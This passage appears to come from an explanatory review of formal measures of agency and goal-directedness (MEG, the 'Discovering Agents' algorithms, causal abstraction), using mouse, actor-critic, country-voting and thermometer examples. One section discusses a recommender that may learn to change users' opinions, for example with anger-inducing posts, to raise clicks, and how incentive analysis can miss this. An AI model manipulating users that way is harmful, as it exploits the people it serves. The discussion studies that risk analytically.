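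*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, offers a single number instead, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. Their example is also a mouse, but this one can see the cheese and there is no ice. The model has three variables, none of which is a mechanism variable: the side the cheese is on (S), whether the mouse goes towards or away from the cheese (D), and whether the mouse gets it (T).

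To compute MEG, an analyst first chooses a goal, which here gives the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse with that goal may be more or less competent, so to model how it might behave, MacDermott and colleagues consider every average score it could achieve and, for each one, take the most random (maximum-entropy) policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does.

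In this example, these policies go towards the cheese with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2β)). The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes almost certain to choose the cheese. MEG is the predictive score of whichever of these policies best matches the mouse's actual behaviour, minus the score of a random guess:

MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(D | S)] − ln(1/2).

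Here P_β is the probability that the policy gives to what the mouse did, and E is an average over the mouse's behaviour.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best match has β = ln 2, which also gives 80%. Its predictive score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. We can perfectly predict a mouse that always goes towards the cheese by assuming it wants cheese, so its predictive score is 0 and its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

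| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the formula allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they note that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

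A policy's score doesn't depend on whether it can still learn. The frozen policy that follows the cheese gets 0.69. A thermostat that always turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one would get the same score for each decision, assuming it aims to keep the room at 20°C.

In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues compare MEG with the 2022 approach. They object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can draw the mouse that sees the cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the 2022 algorithms find an agent only when those variables are included. The MEG score is the same for both drawings. They also object that the 2022 approach needs some variable in the model to represent the agent's utility. In MEG, the analyst adds the utility to the model as a hypothesis about the system.

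They also consider MEG more practical, and they tested it in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. As the target area grew from one square to four, the MEG score for an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when a goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it. But to use MEG, analysts need to be able to run different policies in the environment, and the calculation may be too demanding for large problems.

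### What MEG misses without interventions

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can identify a goal that fits a system's behaviour only in the conditions observed. Interventions might expose such a spurious goal, because a true goal should still predict behaviour when conditions change.

The ice shows how this could work. On ordinary ice, the frozen policy that follows the cheese and a mouse that can adapt both score 0.69. Suppose the ice is reversed in half of the runs, and the model includes the kind of ice as a variable the mouse can respond to. The adaptable mouse still scores 0.69 because it makes the better choice every time, while the frozen policy's score drops to 0 because it does so only half the time.

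So MEG can reproduce the causal verdict on the frozen policy if the data include the right interventions, but the result depends on how often they occur. If the ice is reversed in only one run in ten, the frozen policy still makes the better choice 90% of the time and scores 0.37. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the unusual conditions, because the formula doesn't specify it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Some of their examples are variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, they argue, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes, random behaviour is indistinguishable from the best behaviour.

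These two examples are weak objections to MEG. When every choice brings the same reward, the most random policy is to choose at random, so the formula gives a score of 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that MEG gives 0 when there is no cheese, but object that this makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is a problem only if a score of 0 is meant to show that the mouse doesn't want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence for a goal, and that a lack of evidence needn't mean the goal is absent.

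Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and take account of each other's moves. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that calculating it quickly becomes intractable. MEG assumes a single agent, so it doesn't cover this case. The 2022 framework allows several agents whose decision rules depend on one another, but it assumes that each agent responds optimally to the others, which requires the same kind of calculation.

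Their most serious objection is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or save it for later. If the mouse has only encountered one kind of cheese and has always eaten it at once, all these goals predict the same behaviour and get the same MEG score. An experimenter can separate any two of them, for example by swapping the cheese for a different kind, but somebody has to think of each alternative first, and the list is endless. The 2022 algorithms have the same problem, since they can only identify U as what the mouse wants, and the modeller decided what U stands for.

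Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many interacting agents, although they accept that the existing measures may be useful in suitable settings. Their conclusion is right about the choice of goal and variables, which the analyst has to make. But two analysts who agree on those will both calculate 0.19 for the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and they can run the experiment to find out whether the mouse adapts to reversed ice.

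## An actor-critic learner, a recommender and other systems with disputed graphs

Safety researchers draw these graphs partly to work out what a system has a reason to influence. In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if controlling that variable is a way for it to gain utility. The paper proves that a graph with one decision allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. The mouse's graph is D → X → U, so the mouse can have an incentive to control its position, X. It can't have an incentive to control a logbook of its meals, because no arrow leads from the logbook to its reward.

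This path test gives the right answer only if the graph is right, and for some systems it is hard to tell which graph to draw.

### An actor and a critic that together pursue a reward

Kenton and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example of a reasonable-looking graph that misleads, which he raised privately in 2019. The system is an *actor-critic* learner, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate.

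In an actor-critic version of the mouse on ice, the mouse's choice is A, its position is S and its reward is R, which is 1 if it gets the cheese. The critic outputs Q, a pair of estimates of the chance of cheese after going left and after going right. The actor maximises Y = Q(A), the estimate for the action it takes. The critic maximises W = −(R − Y)², so it does best when its estimate equals the true chance. On ordinary ice the true chances are 0.30 for left and 0.70 for right, and the actor goes right.

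In the graph that troubled Christiano, the critic makes the only decision and the actor's choice is a chance variable. The critic's output affects the critic's utility along the path Q → Y → W. The mouse's position and the cheese aren't on that path, so by the path test the critic has no incentive to influence them. Yet the mouse heads for whichever side gives it the better chance of cheese, and changes direction once the critic has learned that the ice is reversed.

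Kenton and colleagues reply that their algorithms would not produce this graph. To test for an arrow from the ice to the critic, S̃ → Q̃, the experimenter reverses the ice while keeping the actor going right. The correct estimate for going right falls from 0.70 to 0.30, so the critic responds and the arrow is present. To test for an arrow from the ice to the actor, S̃ → Ã, the experimenter holds the critic's estimates fixed instead.

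| Ice | Critic's estimates (left, right) | Actor goes | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.30, 0.70 | right | 0.70 |
| reversed, estimates held fixed | 0.30, 0.70 | right | 0.30 |
| reversed, critic relearns | 0.70, 0.30 | left | 0.70 |

With the estimates fixed, the actor moves right on either kind of ice, so there is no arrow S̃ → Ã. The ice affects the actor only through the critic. The terminal arrows are Ỹ → Ã and W̃ → Q̃, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents, an actor with utility Y and a critic with utility W.

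That identifies the mistake in the single-agent graph, which treats A as a chance variable. It doesn't explain why the mouse gets the cheese, since neither agent has the cheese as its utility and the path test covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say an explanation would need a new incentive concept for several agents, one that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic. They also draw a coarser graph, A → S → R, in which a single agent chooses A to maximise the reward. The path test gives the expected answer on that graph, but "Discovering Agents" doesn't show why the coarser graph is legitimate. Roman Leventov, commenting on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, also preferred a single agent, with the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind the actor's choice.

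Jørgensen and colleagues gave a proof in 2026 using *causal abstraction*, a way to check whether a simple model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The modeller specifies which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, and how to translate interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. The simple model passes if both models give the same probabilities after every intervention that has a translation. It is a *strong* abstraction if, in addition, every intervention on the simple model's mechanisms is the translation of at least one intervention on the detailed model.

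For the mouse, let s₀ and s₁ be the chances of ending up on the right after choosing left and right, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of finding cheese on the left and on the right. An accurate critic's estimates are

Q(left) = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁ and Q(right) = (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁.

A single agent that wanted cheese would compare these two quantities. So for any values of the four numbers, the pair and the single agent choose the same side, provided they break ties the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair and its agent maximises the reward.

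The proof assumes that the critic is right about both actions. But a critic that only minimises its error needs to be right only about the action the actor takes. Suppose the ice is reversed and the critic's estimates are 0.30 for right and 0 for left, which the actor never tries. The actor keeps going right, and neither the actor nor the critic can improve its own score. The mouse gets the cheese 30% of the time when it could get it 70% of the time by going left, so the pair doesn't behave like an agent that maximises reward. The single-agent model also has no variable for the critic, so it can't predict what happens if somebody tampers with the estimates, as in the middle row of the table.

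Any variable counts as an agent if its utility can be constant. This single agent isn't trivial in that way, because its utility is the reward and it chooses differently on the two kinds of ice. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, under certain conditions, that parts whose rules never adapt can't combine into a non-trivial agent. The result holds only if the summary keeps whatever the parts observe. If a modeller leaves out what the frozen cheese-following policy sees, its fixed rule appears to change.

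### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues then tried the idea on groups of people by simulating five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is az − bz² − dT², where z is their own country's pollution and T is the world total, and citizens differ in a, b and d. The researchers lowered a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed how much each country then polluted.

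The simple model replaces the citizens with five national agents, each with a utility function of the same form. A neural network trained on 1,000 examples translates changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the national agents' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues tested the model on 500 new examples against a baseline that always predicts unchanged pollution levels.

| Voting rule | Model's error | Baseline error | Change in error |
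|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form the model assumes, so the national agents were certain to fit, and the result is mainly a test of the learning procedure. The median vote is more informative because a good fit was not guaranteed.

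The random dictator result is harder to interpret. A randomly chosen citizen sets each country's policy, so the country behaves just like a rational agent on any one draw, but a different one each time. The model can't predict who will be drawn, and the baseline's error is almost four times as high as under the other rules. The definition of abstraction compares probabilities of outcomes, whereas this score compares single predictions with single outcomes. A collective description might therefore still work despite the high error.

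### A recommender that learns from the people it has influenced

Everitt and colleagues applied their path test to a system that chooses posts to get clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, which affects what the user clicks on. The system may therefore have an incentive to change opinions, for example by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. They proposed rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks instead, based on a model of the user's original opinions. No path then runs from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward, so under the test the system has no incentive to change opinions.

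Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, later argued that this conclusion depends on how the developers obtained the user model. If the developers fitted it to past clicks, their data include clicks by people whose opinions earlier posts had changed. If those people had reacted differently to the posts, the predictions would be different. So there is an arrow H̃2 → Ũ, where H2 is the user's opinions after seeing the posts and U is the predicted clicks. Since the recommender's decision rule responds to Ũ, it also responds indirectly to how posts change people.

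Suppose users click on calm posts 50% of the time and on angry posts 40% of the time at first, but 70% once earlier angry posts have made them angry. If most of the data come from users who are already angry, the predictor will predict more clicks for angry posts, and the recommender will show those. If angry posts stopped having this effect on users, new data would show a 40% click rate for them, and a retrained recommender would switch to calm posts. Kenton and colleagues interpret this kind of adaptation as goal-directed influence on the user.

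Everitt and colleagues had warned in their text that the predictor must estimate whether the *original* user would click, without the effect of earlier posts, and suggested training it on posts offered individually. In the example, that predictor would give angry posts a 40% chance of a click, and the recommender would show calm ones. But the safe and unsafe versions have the same object-level graph, so an analyst who looks only at that graph can't tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow.

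Researchers often assume the stronger principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, under which mechanisms don't affect one another and knowing one provides no information about the others. Neither part holds for the mouse. The second fails because, if we know that the cheese is usually on the right and that the mouse has learned to go right, we can infer that the ice usually carries the mouse in the direction it heads.

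Machine-learning researchers use the principle for tasks such as inferring causes from data. Kenton and colleagues argue that it fails for any agent's decision rule and for any mechanism relevant to such a rule, which limits these methods to data from processes without agents. They expect problems with sociological data and with data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. Click data from a recommender that developers keep retraining seems to combine the two. Kenton and colleagues hope that Algorithm 1 could find the dependent mechanisms, so that researchers know where the principle still applies.

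### Agents that the algorithms merge or miss

Kenton and colleagues report two cases in which their algorithms give the wrong answer, both of which break the assumption about how each agent's decisions connect to its utilities. One is an *assistance game*, in which a robot helps a human. The human knows their own preferences, the robot has to infer them from the human's actions, and both have the same utility. Algorithm 1 draws the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 merges the human and the robot into a single agent, as it would two mice with the same reward. This hides the difference in what they know, which is the main feature of the game.

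Jørgensen and colleagues use an example to show that two agents with the same utility may not behave as one. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. The two players would do the same if each assumed the other would adapt to its choice. Jørgensen and colleagues call this *first mover* rationality.

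Kenton and colleagues suggest a way to tell apart agents that share a utility, which is to check whether their decision rules depend on each other in a cycle. Such a cycle shouldn't occur among the decisions of a single agent that remembers enough. Here each player's best choice depends on the other's, so the check would correctly find two agents.

The other failure occurs when an agent's decision doesn't affect its own utility. An example is a tax inspector who cares only about whether people declare their income honestly. People file before they know whether the inspector will audit them. An audit can't change what they declared, so the graph has no path from the audit decision to the inspector's utility. But a known *policy* of auditing makes people more honest, because the inspector's decision rule affects the taxpayers' decision rule, which affects what they declare.

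The algorithms miss this agent because they assume that each agent takes the others' rules as given. Under that assumption, the inspector has no reason to prefer auditing to not auditing, so the inspector's rule never responds to anything, and Algorithm 2 labels both the audit and the inspector's utility as chance. The MEG measure also misses the inspector, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is zero for any utility the decision can't affect. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use their decision rules in this way. This gap is serious because threats and promises often work like the inspector's policy.

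### Which variables belong in the graph?

Even when all the assumptions hold, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. "Discovering Agents" gives the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. If the graph contains all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the finished thermometer is the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is the decision and the finished thermometer is the utility.

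"Discovering Agents" argues that these graphs don't contradict one another. When the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the process that turns a blueprint into a thermometer, and a new temperature scale doesn't affect that process. When the graph leaves out the blueprint, the mechanism is which kind of thermometer gets made, and a new scale does affect that.

Leaving out a variable can do more harm in the mouse example. If the model omits the reward, the algorithms label the mouse's position as its utility, so the mouse appears to want to be on the right. This predicts its behaviour well until somebody moves the cheese to the left. The mouse then learns to go left, although nothing in the model has changed.

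Critics object that the definition comes with no method for choosing the variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms don't provide one. They advise choosing variables that can be measured and intervened on, and where no value of one excludes a value of another. This rules out using the contents of each square as variables, since a mouse on the left square can't also be on the right one. But it doesn't single out the mouse's choice, position and reward as the variables to use.

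A 2024 forum post, *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, offers a further criterion, based on earlier work on abstraction. A variable is a good choice if every more detailed way of setting it to a given value has the same effect. "The mouse sets off" fails, because setting off to the right leads to cheese 70% of the time and setting off to the left only 30%. "The mouse sets off to the right" passes if it doesn't matter which foot the mouse starts with. But the blueprint and the finished thermometer could both pass, so the criterion can't be used to choose between them.

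Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can determine whether a system has agency without first adopting a *reference frame*. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Applying each condition requires a prior choice. We can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick with or without the stick. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has that temperature as its goal. A fixed rule from observations to actions is adaptive if adaptation means any change in output, but not if it means a change in the rule. The cheese-following policy raised the same difficulty. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the choice of variables, for which they cite Kenton and colleagues.

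Abel and colleagues hold that two plausible sets of variables can give different answers about whether there is an agent at all. This goes further than the thermometer example, in which all three graphs contain one. Kenton and colleagues allow that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms find any agents, although Zachary Kenton later expected that it wouldn't. The algorithms find none if the graph leaves out everything the agent cares about, as a graph of the mouse's choice and the weather outside does. Finding no agent is less informative than finding one, because a mouse that doesn't respond to the weather may still respond to something else, while a mouse that changes direction on reversed ice has shown that it adapts.

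Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not yet offer a formal definition of a frame or a proof. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert velocities between frames and agree about whether two objects will collide. Abstraction similarly connects the two-agent and one-agent graphs of the actor and critic, which count agents differently but predict the same choice on every kind of ice. The mouse graph without the reward makes a wrong prediction when the cheese moves, which is a reason to reject it. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame.

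The dependence on variables qualifies the definition but doesn't undermine it. Anyone who claims that something is a decision has to list the variables, and experiments can then show whether the claim is true and whether the list omits something important. This helps less when an analyst faces an unfamiliar system. Someone who suspects that a recommender is changing people's opinions can add those opinions to the graph and test for a response, but the algorithms won't add them if nobody thinks to include them.
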